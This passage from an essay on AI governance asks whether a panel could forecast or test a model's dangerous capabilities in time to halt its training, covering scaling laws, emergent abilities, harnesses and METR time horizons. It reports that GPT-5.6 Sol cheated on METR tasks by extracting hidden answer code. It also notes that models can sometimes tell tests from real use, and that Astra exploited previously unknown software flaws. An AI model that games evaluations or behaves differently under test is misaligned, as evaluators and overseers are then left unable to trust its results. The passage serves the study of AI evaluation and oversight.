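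Weinberg rejected the option of creating a "regulatory science" with lower standards of proof. He wanted regulators to stop asking scientists for more than they can provide.

### Sorting a question before the decision

Brooks wanted to split Weinberg's single category into questions science can never answer and questions it has not yet answered. Adding questions science has already answered and questions of value makes four categories. Which category a factual question belongs in depends on the particular decision being made and its stated deadline and budget.

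1. *Answered.* The evidence already exists, and people with opposed interests accept it. That high doses of X-rays cause mutations in mice is an example.
2. *Answerable in the time and at the cost available.* Someone can describe a study that would settle the matter before the decision is due, and someone can pay for it. The doubts about emergency cooling fell here as long as the licensing boards could wait for the experiments.
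3. *Answerable only in principle.* Some observation would settle the matter, but nobody can make it in time or at a bearable price. Running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years belongs here. So does any question that people can answer only by going ahead and seeing what happens.
4. *A question of value.* People could agree on every fact and still disagree. When regulators set a limit at one-tenth of the lowest dose with a demonstrable effect, scientists can establish that dose, but Weinberg pointed out that they cannot settle on scientific grounds whether a safety factor of ten is enough.

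A factual question can fall into the third category for reasons that have very different consequences. Nobody could detect the effect of 150 millirems of radiation on mice because any effect was tiny, which was itself somewhat reassuring. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg even compared the public alarm over such exposures to the witch hunts. The danger of an unfinished AI model is hard to determine because the model does not exist yet, which gives no reason to think the danger is small.

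The panel also has some control over the deadline. While training continues, the panel must reach a view by the next checkpoint, which is too soon for a three-month study to help. If training pauses for three months, the study can be finished in time, and the question moves from the third category to the second.

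## Predicting what a model will be able to do before its training is finished

A panel that halts training because of a forecast has to predict, before a model exists, what it will be able to do. Developers usually make such a forecast in four steps. They train a series of small models and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, that relates the models' loss to their size and training data. They extend the curve to the size of the planned model. They use the predicted loss to estimate success on a downstream task, meaning one people care about, such as writing code. Finally, they allow for what further training and tools will add. Forecasts of the loss can be very accurate when the curve is extended only moderately. Estimates of task success based on the loss are much less certain, and the effects of later training are even harder to predict.

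### Forecasting the loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the training program computes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. It is also the natural logarithm of perplexity, the score on which Pachocki proposed to base common limits, so a perplexity of 2 is a loss of 0.69.

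The most widely used scaling law has the form

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Researchers estimate the five constants from small runs.

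Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget *C* has to trade parameters against data. At the best trade-off both penalties shrink at the same rate as the budget grows, and the avoidable part of the loss follows a power law:

*L* − *E* ∝ *C*^(−*αβ*/(*α* + *β*)).

If *α* and *β* were both 0.3, for instance, the exponent would be −0.15, and ten times the computation would cut the avoidable loss by 29 per cent. The next tenfold increase would cut the remainder by another 29 per cent.

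Small runs reveal this law only if researchers tune their hyperparameters well. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it at 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. It appeared at 64 combinations and was accurate at 256. Poor tuning was much of the reason earlier researchers had concluded that models this small were unreliable guides to larger ones. Tuning is practical at this scale because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

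Extending the curve far beyond the data is riskier. In the same paper, Lourie and colleagues refit the curve to independent samples of small runs. The curves agreed well near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of *E*, the floor that none of the small models had come close to reaching.

Two curves can nearly match for small training runs and still give different predictions for large ones. In an invented example, one curve is 1.5 + 2.5/*C*^0.1 and the other is 2 + 2/*C*^0.134, where *C* is the computation as a multiple of the smallest run. At 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest run, they differ by less than 0.02, so a forecaster with runs of those sizes could hardly choose between them. They differ by about 0.09 at 10,000 times and about 0.19 at a million times. If Pachocki's scores are losses of this kind, 0.09 is slightly more than the gap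 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Fifty steps in a row

Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the panel could not tell which tasks the model can do. Part of the difficulty is that the chance of failure compounds over the steps of a task. If a task has 50 steps, the model must get every one right, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, then the chance of finishing the task is *p*^50.

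| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

An evaluator who scores each step of a task will see a model improve steadily, but one who records only whether the model finished will see almost no progress until its reliability on each step reaches 90 per cent, and then a sharp jump.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about emergent abilities. In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term for abilities that small models lack and that appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises their argument that accuracy and exact match, which give no credit for a nearly correct answer, jump sharply, while the underlying probabilities improve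 smoothly and predictably with scale.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jump still matters to the owner of the power company, who loses nothing to an intruder that fails at step 40. But the panel could forecast it by extrapolating the reliability of each step and raising the result to the fiftieth power. Small errors in the estimate for each step would lead to large errors in the forecast. A forecaster who predicts 98 per cent reliability per step will predict a 36 per cent chance of completing all fifty, but the true chance is 22 per cent if the reliability is 97 per cent, and 60 per cent if it is 99.

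The underlying probabilities do not always improve smoothly, however. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the Pythia models, a public family with checkpoints saved throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that differed in their random starting point. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, the probability a model gave the correct next token stayed very small for much of the run and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this rise varied from run to run. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some of the smaller models never did.

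Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause of the jump in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when it predicts the next one. The jump came when several heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint just before the jump, it recovered most of the missing ability. The jump was not a product of the choice of metric, since the researchers measured the probability itself. Their tasks were very simple, though, and a complex ability may depend on hundreds of such small acquisitions, so it could still improve gradually.

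Chance can also obscure how a skill emerges as models get larger. Suppose two of ten small models learn a skill, then five of ten medium ones, then nine of ten large ones. The average score rises steadily, although each model either has the skill or lacks it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports such a split among models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than they had practised on. At many sizes, the scores fell into a high cluster and a low one. The researchers could produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump for the same task by selecting different random starting points.

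This makes the forecast similar to Weinberg's comparison between road deaths and individual drivers. With enough small runs, researchers can learn how often models of a given size acquire a skill, but a developer trains its largest model only once. The randomness seems to matter most around the size at which a skill first becomes learnable, which is also where applying a halting rule would most require a forecast.

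### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a model's loss predicts its success on a task. They used results from an earlier project that tested models on 46 tasks, and checked whether performance followed a standard formula in which the score is a straight-line function of an exponential of the loss. Performance followed the formula closely on 18 of the tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, it got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

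The 39 per cent is the share of tasks that fit one family of curves, though later papers often cite it as the share that researchers can predict. Some tasks on which performance jumped suddenly might fit a different curve, and a curve that closely fits existing models may still forecast the next one badly. The figure also comes from one collection of small models and ordinary academic tests, so it is weak evidence of what proportion of dangerous abilities anyone could forecast.

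Lourie and colleagues' comparison of two projects is more troubling, because it shows that a trend can depend on details of the test. Of the ten tasks the projects shared, three scaled differently. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores rose and fell as the loss improved, while the other's followed a clean curve. The projects differed in details as small as the number of answers offered for each question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On one task, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another, but the order reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead.

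A partial remedy comes from a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models with the same training data and the same perplexity have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) assumes this and checks it on a few easy tasks, where two types of model followed a common trend. If the finding holds generally, a developer that keeps its data fixed can treat the loss as a summary of everything the model can do.

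A model's loss would be of limited use to a panel trying to predict what a frontier model will be able to do. The panel could infer one model's abilities from those of another that had reached the same loss, but no earlier model has reached a frontier model's loss. Developers also change their training data from one generation to the next, and loss is a poor guide to ability when models differ in data and later training. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared the result with the models' ranking on six hard reasoning tests. The average correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A common limit on perplexity, which is calculated from loss, would have the same weakness if regulators applied it to companies with different data.

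### Giving small models part of the answer

Performance on hard tasks is especially difficult to forecast because small models score close to zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Some researchers fit their curves only to models large enough to score above chance, which makes the forecast expensive. Others measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, or let it try each problem repeatedly until it succeeds.

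van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a cheaper way to get a signal. They made the test easier by degrees, by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. Even weak models then scored above zero, and their scores rose smoothly with the amount of help. Help and computation turned out to be roughly interchangeable. In its simplest form, their law is

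accuracy = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), with *z* = *a* log₁₀ *C* + *b* *H* + *c*,

where *C* is the training computation, *H* the amount of help, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that the researchers fit to the results. One unit of help is worth as much as multiplying the computation by 10^(*b*/*a*). Small models with a lot of help therefore trace out the curve that large models will follow with none, and the forecaster reads off the prediction by setting *H* to zero. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling.

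They tested the method on Delphi, an open series of language models that differ mainly in scale, using a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The largest model took 10²³ operations to train and solved 25.9 per cent of the problems. The method predicted this score to within 3 percentage points from models trained with at most a thousandth of that computation, even though those models solved no more than about 2 per cent of the problems without hints. A standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the largest model's computation improved it by only one point. Across several families of models and three tests of mathematics and general knowledge, using hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. The standard method's worst forecast was nearly 100 per cent for a model that scored 12.

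Luck in the individual runs also mattered here. The most accurate forecasts came from averaging three training runs at nearly every model size, which gave an average error of 3.3 points. The average error rose to 10.2 points with a single run at each size.

van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety evaluations, though they consider it worthwhile. It requires a correct worked solution to every problem. For a cyberattack, testers could perhaps use the record of a past intrusion and let the model take over partway through. That would help to forecast when models will be able to repeat attacks that people already know how to carry out. The method has nothing to work with where no one has a solution, as with a new kind of weapon.

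### What later training and tools add

Most of these studies used models straight from pre-training. Later stages of training can make a model much better at solving problems, and developers may also give it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. In the 50-step example, if a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, its reliability rises to 97.5 per cent per step and its chance of finishing rises from 8 to 28 per cent, even if its loss on ordinary text stays the same.

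Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, dealt with this variety by estimating an upper boundary on scores. They collected scores on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for about 5,000 models and evaluated over 2,000 more, nearly all of which had gone through later training. For each amount of initial training computation, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models fell below. This boundary rose with computation along a smooth S-shaped curve. At 10²⁴ operations, it was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on difficult mathematics.

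Zhang and colleagues then checked whether a boundary drawn from one period's models still held for the next period's. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. In mathematics the boundary kept moving up. For models with 13 billion parameters, they estimated that the best attainable score rose from 3 per cent at the start of their data to 94 per cent at the end. Some of that gain may have come from longer initial training, because the estimate fixes only the number of parameters. Even so, someone who had judged a 13-billion-parameter model by the early period's methods would have badly underestimated what later models of that size could do.

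The boundary is useful to a developer that is catching up, because others have already shown what models trained with the same amount of computation can do. It is less useful to a panel monitoring the leading developer, because the main test covered only amounts of computation that earlier models had used, and so did not involve forecasting a larger model. The boundary is also drawn so that one model in 50 lies above it, and a halting rule is meant to catch exceptional models.

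Developers have wanted to make such forecasts for some time. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its 2023 report on GPT-4, treated predicting training statistics and benchmark results from smaller runs as an engineering goal.

### What a checkpoint adds

Before training starts, all the evidence comes from other models, but once a run is under way, the panel also has a record of the model itself. It no longer has to assume that the large model will behave like smaller related models, and it can compare the forecast loss with the actual loss. If a test shows that the checkpoint already has the capability named in the trigger, the panel doesn't need a forecast.

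A checkpoint also contains signs of progress that its test scores don't show. Patel and colleagues gave models the text of an expert's solution and recorded how well they predicted each token. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps in the expert's solution. The researchers summarised these records in 80 ways and, for each test, picked the summary that had extrapolated best in the early part of the run. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests after 1.4 million steps and almost 18 times as much computation.

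Patel and colleagues' forecasts missed by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on the loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on the amount of computation. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and on one of the others it missed by 6.9 points while the forecast based on computation was almost exactly right. A panel that had to rule on a single ability would not know beforehand which method to trust. Patel and colleagues did not predict final accuracy on hard reasoning tests from early checkpoints, or test the method on tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

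Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs to forecast new ones, instead of choosing a formula. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard S-shaped law had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers had given it the true future loss. The network also worked on model families that were not in its training data, and on some models with many more parameters than those that were. Its uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate, since 77.6 per cent of the results fell inside ranges that should have contained 80 per cent.

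An error of two points is less impressive on tasks where scores vary little between models. On the ten main benchmarks in that study, guessing the average score of past models would have been off by 2.4 to 8.8 points. All the tasks also involved classification, and choosing among given answers is very different from carrying out an attack.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that does most to improve problem-solving, may also be harder to forecast. In this stage, the training program rewards a model for good results instead of for predicting the next token. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed forecasters the first fifth of the training curve from each of 682 real runs and asked them to predict the rest. The forecasters included 11 language models, which could also read descriptions of the experiments and their code. A skill score of 0 meant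 doing no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 meant a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On rewards from reinforcement learning, they scored 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method could reliably identify in advance which runs would fail. A panel would also still have to infer a model's capabilities from the predicted curve.

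A checkpoint that shows no dangerous capability offers limited reassurance. In Baherwani and colleagues' training runs of 143,000 steps, a model could appear to lack a skill at one checkpoint and have it 1,000 steps later. The researchers gave the earlier checkpoint the skill by using attention patterns from the later one, so they could explain the jump only after it had happened. Inspecting a checkpoint might give real warning if someone could find the beginnings of such patterns beforehand, but Baherwani and colleagues did not attempt this.

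### Is this step trans-scientific?

The panel's question about future capability combines several questions, which fall into different categories among the four at the end of the last section.

| What the panel wants to know | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The loss of the finished model | Answerable in time, if the data stay the same and the extrapolation is moderate | Well-tuned small runs are cheap, and the law is reliable near the data |
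| Its score on a known task | Answerable in time for some tasks | Forecasters first have to show that the task scales predictably |
| Whether this run will acquire a skill that only some runs acquire | Answerable only in principle, until a checkpoint shows the skill | Nobody can afford many full-size runs |
| What future training methods and tools will add | Answerable only in principle | The gain depends on techniques that people have yet to invent |
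| Which abilities will appear that nobody has thought of | Answerable only in principle | There is no task on which to measure a trend |
| How large a forecasting error to tolerate | A question of value | Someone has to weigh needless halts against missed dangers |

There is a good case that capability is hard to forecast mostly because the science is young. Several obstacles that looked fundamental turned out to have ordinary causes. Small models seemed too erratic to support a scaling law until researchers tuned them properly, and hard tasks seemed to give no signal until van Adrichem and colleagues supplied hints. Hu and colleagues conclude that the limits of existing scaling laws are "not fundamental to the prediction problem" and come from the narrow range of curves researchers have allowed. Even Lourie, Hu and Cho, whose count is the standard evidence for pessimism, describe downstream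 scaling laws as unreliable under current practice. They compare this to early neural networks, which were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how to set them up.

Better theory could also replace experiments that are too expensive to run, as it could for Weinberg's mouse experiment. The theory would have to explain which skills a model learns and in what order, and the work on attention patterns is a small start.

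This case is strongest for tasks that someone has already named and can score. The successes so far involve such tasks, and models that already existed when the researchers tested their methods, so a poor forecast had no consequences and the researchers could refine their approach. Fitting a better curve will not identify a task that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki did not know which abilities to look for, and none of these methods would have identified them.

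Future training methods are a more fundamental obstacle. A forecaster would need to know next year's techniques to predict in detail what they will add to a model, and anyone who knew them could use them now. Researchers can still extrapolate the past rate of improvement, as they can with Zhang and colleagues' moving boundary in mathematics, but that rate is an average over many inventions and cannot be used to predict an unusual one. A detailed forecast depends on what particular people will think of, so it resembles Weinberg's example of the individual more than his example of the mice.

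The panel can avoid part of the difficulty by asking how likely the finished model is to complete a particular intrusion with a given set of tools. A forecaster can answer with a probability, explain the method behind it, and turn out to be right or wrong. The broader question of whether the model will be able to do something dangerous has no answer that anyone can check in advance.

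## Testing what a model can do, and showing what it cannot do

Once a checkpoint exists, the panel can test it as well as forecast from it. One successful break-in to the copy of the power company's network proves that the model can do it, but repeated failures show only that these testers found no way to make it succeed with their tools and budget. Another team might get the same checkpoint to succeed a week later.

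Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may reword the instructions, give the model tools, train it further or let it compute for longer. If the model still fails, someone can always question whether the testers tried hard enough, a question that doesn't arise when the model succeeds.

### What 300 failures show

Under the 3/*n* rule, 300 failures still leave open a success rate of 1 per cent. An attacker who made 300 attempts at that rate would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and one who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance. Software can repeat an attack easily, so before a panel treated a 1 per cent rate as reassuring, it would have to know how many attempts an attacker could make.

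Testers often make far fewer attempts at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the non-profit evaluates a model. The testers first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose the software around it and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check afterwards whether it had enough computing time. This usually takes at least one to two weeks. Six attempts are too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, so the chance has to be calculated exactly. If the chance of success is *p*, the chance of six failures is (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches 39 per cent. A model that fails a task all six times might therefore still have a better than one-in-three chance of succeeding on any attempt.

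More attempts would reduce this uncertainty only if they were a fair sample of the attempts people would make in real use. If one fault in the test causes every failure, the testers can repeat the test 3,000 times and learn nothing about what would happen without the fault.

OpenAI found such a fault when it investigated its models' poor results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. A piece of software called a harness shows the model the state of the game, carries out its moves and controls how much the model can remember. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model under test, therefore had to work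 out the game afresh at each turn.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The 3/*n* rule assumes that the harness stays the same, so applying it to those earlier failures would have set a low upper limit on a success rate that turned out to be high with the new settings.

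### Two scores for one model

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, met the same problem in September 2026 with OpenAI's next flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's account of the tests, gives Astra a best score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

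| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The run with OpenAI's features also cost less, about $23,000 compared with $26,000. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with a little, which few testers would have predicted.

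ARC Prize defends reporting both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many press reports, including TNW's own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness.

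A panel deciding on a halt should care more about the higher score, since a customer or a thief would use whatever software works best. But the panel could not assume that anyone had looked for that software. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate low scores on a famous benchmark, but a developer would have a commercial reason not to investigate low scores on a cyberattack test if those scores allowed training to continue.

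### Time horizons and the 16-hour limit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, METR's best-known measure. Human experts work through a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long experts take, at which it should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's working time, and the model typically finishes them several times faster than a person would.

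To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write such a curve is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* the time an expert needs, *h* the horizon, and *b* a constant that controls how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Locating the horizon *h* requires tasks that the model often fails. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours and a model completes 80 per cent of them. If *b* is 1, *h* is 64 hours, but it is 40 hours if *b* is 1.5 and about 160 if *b* is 0.6. The shorter tasks would help to determine *b* if the model failed some of them, but a strong model fails very few, so the data show only that the horizon is long.

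This had become a practical problem by early 2026. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

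The human times are uncertain too, because for some tasks METR had no reliable measurements and relied on experts' guesses. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the task lengths might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A horizon also applies only to a particular kind of work. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

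METR has since run a new round of evaluations, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

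Those last figures are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, horizons grow tenfold in a year. By late 2027 METR would need tasks that take an expert more than ten weeks. Someone would have to design those tasks and pay several people to spend ten weeks on each to measure how long it takes. METR could estimate the times instead, but that would make the scale less certain at the top, which is the part a panel would be reading.

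### When the model cheats

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A longer set of tasks would not have solved this problem. METR (2026) reported three estimates of Sol's horizon, which differ only in how METR scored attempts where it detected cheating.

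| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and discarding those attempts left no data for those tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

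METR usually scores an attempt as a failure if the model cheated. This is sensible for ranking models, since a model should get no credit for stealing the answer, but it is less suitable for a halt trigger. An attempt in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly, and scoring it as a failure assumes that it couldn't. The cheating is also evidence of what the model can do, so a panel worried about models that break into computers or escape the limits people set for them would have reason to record the theft of a hidden answer as a success.

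METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the level OpenAI calls Critical for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well have been right, but it rested largely on forecasting, and a trend fitted to many models cannot identify an exceptional one.

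The same reasoning is stronger when a model differs little from its predecessor. In 2025 METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and found no changes to the model's architecture or training incentives that mattered for the risks it was considering. Weinberg trusted comparisons of this kind between similar reactors, but for both reactors and models, a series of small changes, each judged safe by comparison with the last, can add up to a large one.

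### How far tests resemble use

A success in a test proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test, which are often easier than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on a list of these differences that METR's own researchers published. A computer can score every one of METR's tasks, the model never has to deal with other agents, and few tasks limit its resources or punish its mistakes. In a practice network, for example, an intruder can retry after a mistake that might alert security staff at a real company. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use, so their behavior in a test may be a poor guide to their behavior in real use.

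Results from real work have been less impressive than the horizons suggest. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on figures OpenAI released in November, says the company's coding agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. By METR's definition, their horizon on OpenAI's research work would be about three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks.

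Success also varied widely with the type of work. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 72 per cent at answering technical questions, but only 29 per cent at building environments for training and testing models, and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that test-based charts badly overstate what models can do in real research. OpenAI cautions that staff choose which tasks to hand over and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve, so the success rate can understate progress. This caution applies to Naam's argument as well as to the improvement since March.

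Other evaluators have begun to test less tidy work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's November evaluations, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

These results suggest that a high score does not mean AI will soon replace researchers. An employer wants reliable work across a whole job, which an agent that fails 54 per cent of the time cannot provide. The results are less reassuring about dangerous capabilities, because an attacker may need only one success and can choose a task that models are good at.

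Investigators can avoid the problem of resemblance by studying real use directly. In November METR published a study of how much AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the study's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though with less confidence. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, thought this looked like enough to cross the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. However, METR could carry out the study only because Anthropic had already built the models and put them to work.

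### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers have had to decide what to do when tests are inconclusive, and some have settled on the phrase "could not rule out" for such cases. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant to make a model harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. Its policy requires them for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but "could not rule out" the need for the protections.

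Anthropic was using the phrase in a narrow sense. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, since no finite number of tests can rule out a capability completely, yet Anthropic did rule some things out in the same document. It determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter Level 4 protections, and judged that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had not come close to the Level 3 threshold. Opus 4, however, had done clearly better than the previous model on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tried before. Anthropic was therefore reporting a finding, that Opus 4's results were no longer low enough to conclude with confidence that it fell below the Level 3 threshold.

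After releasing the previous model, Anthropic decided to put the stricter protections on its next most advanced one even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the need arose and to start learning how to improve the protections. Anthropic therefore chose caution before it had the test results it later cited for that choice. The decision may still have been a good one, but someone who accepted every test result could have disagreed with it.

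The choice put a fairly light burden on Anthropic, which could still release the model and reserved the right to remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them. A panel that halted training on the same grounds would impose a much heavier burden, and the developer would dispute the phrase much more strongly.

OpenAI came closer to that situation in August 2026, while it was still developing Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached this view the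 night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's wording grew firmer as evidence came in. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met it.

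The later statement was based on what Astra had done. It scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser, and it combined several new flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

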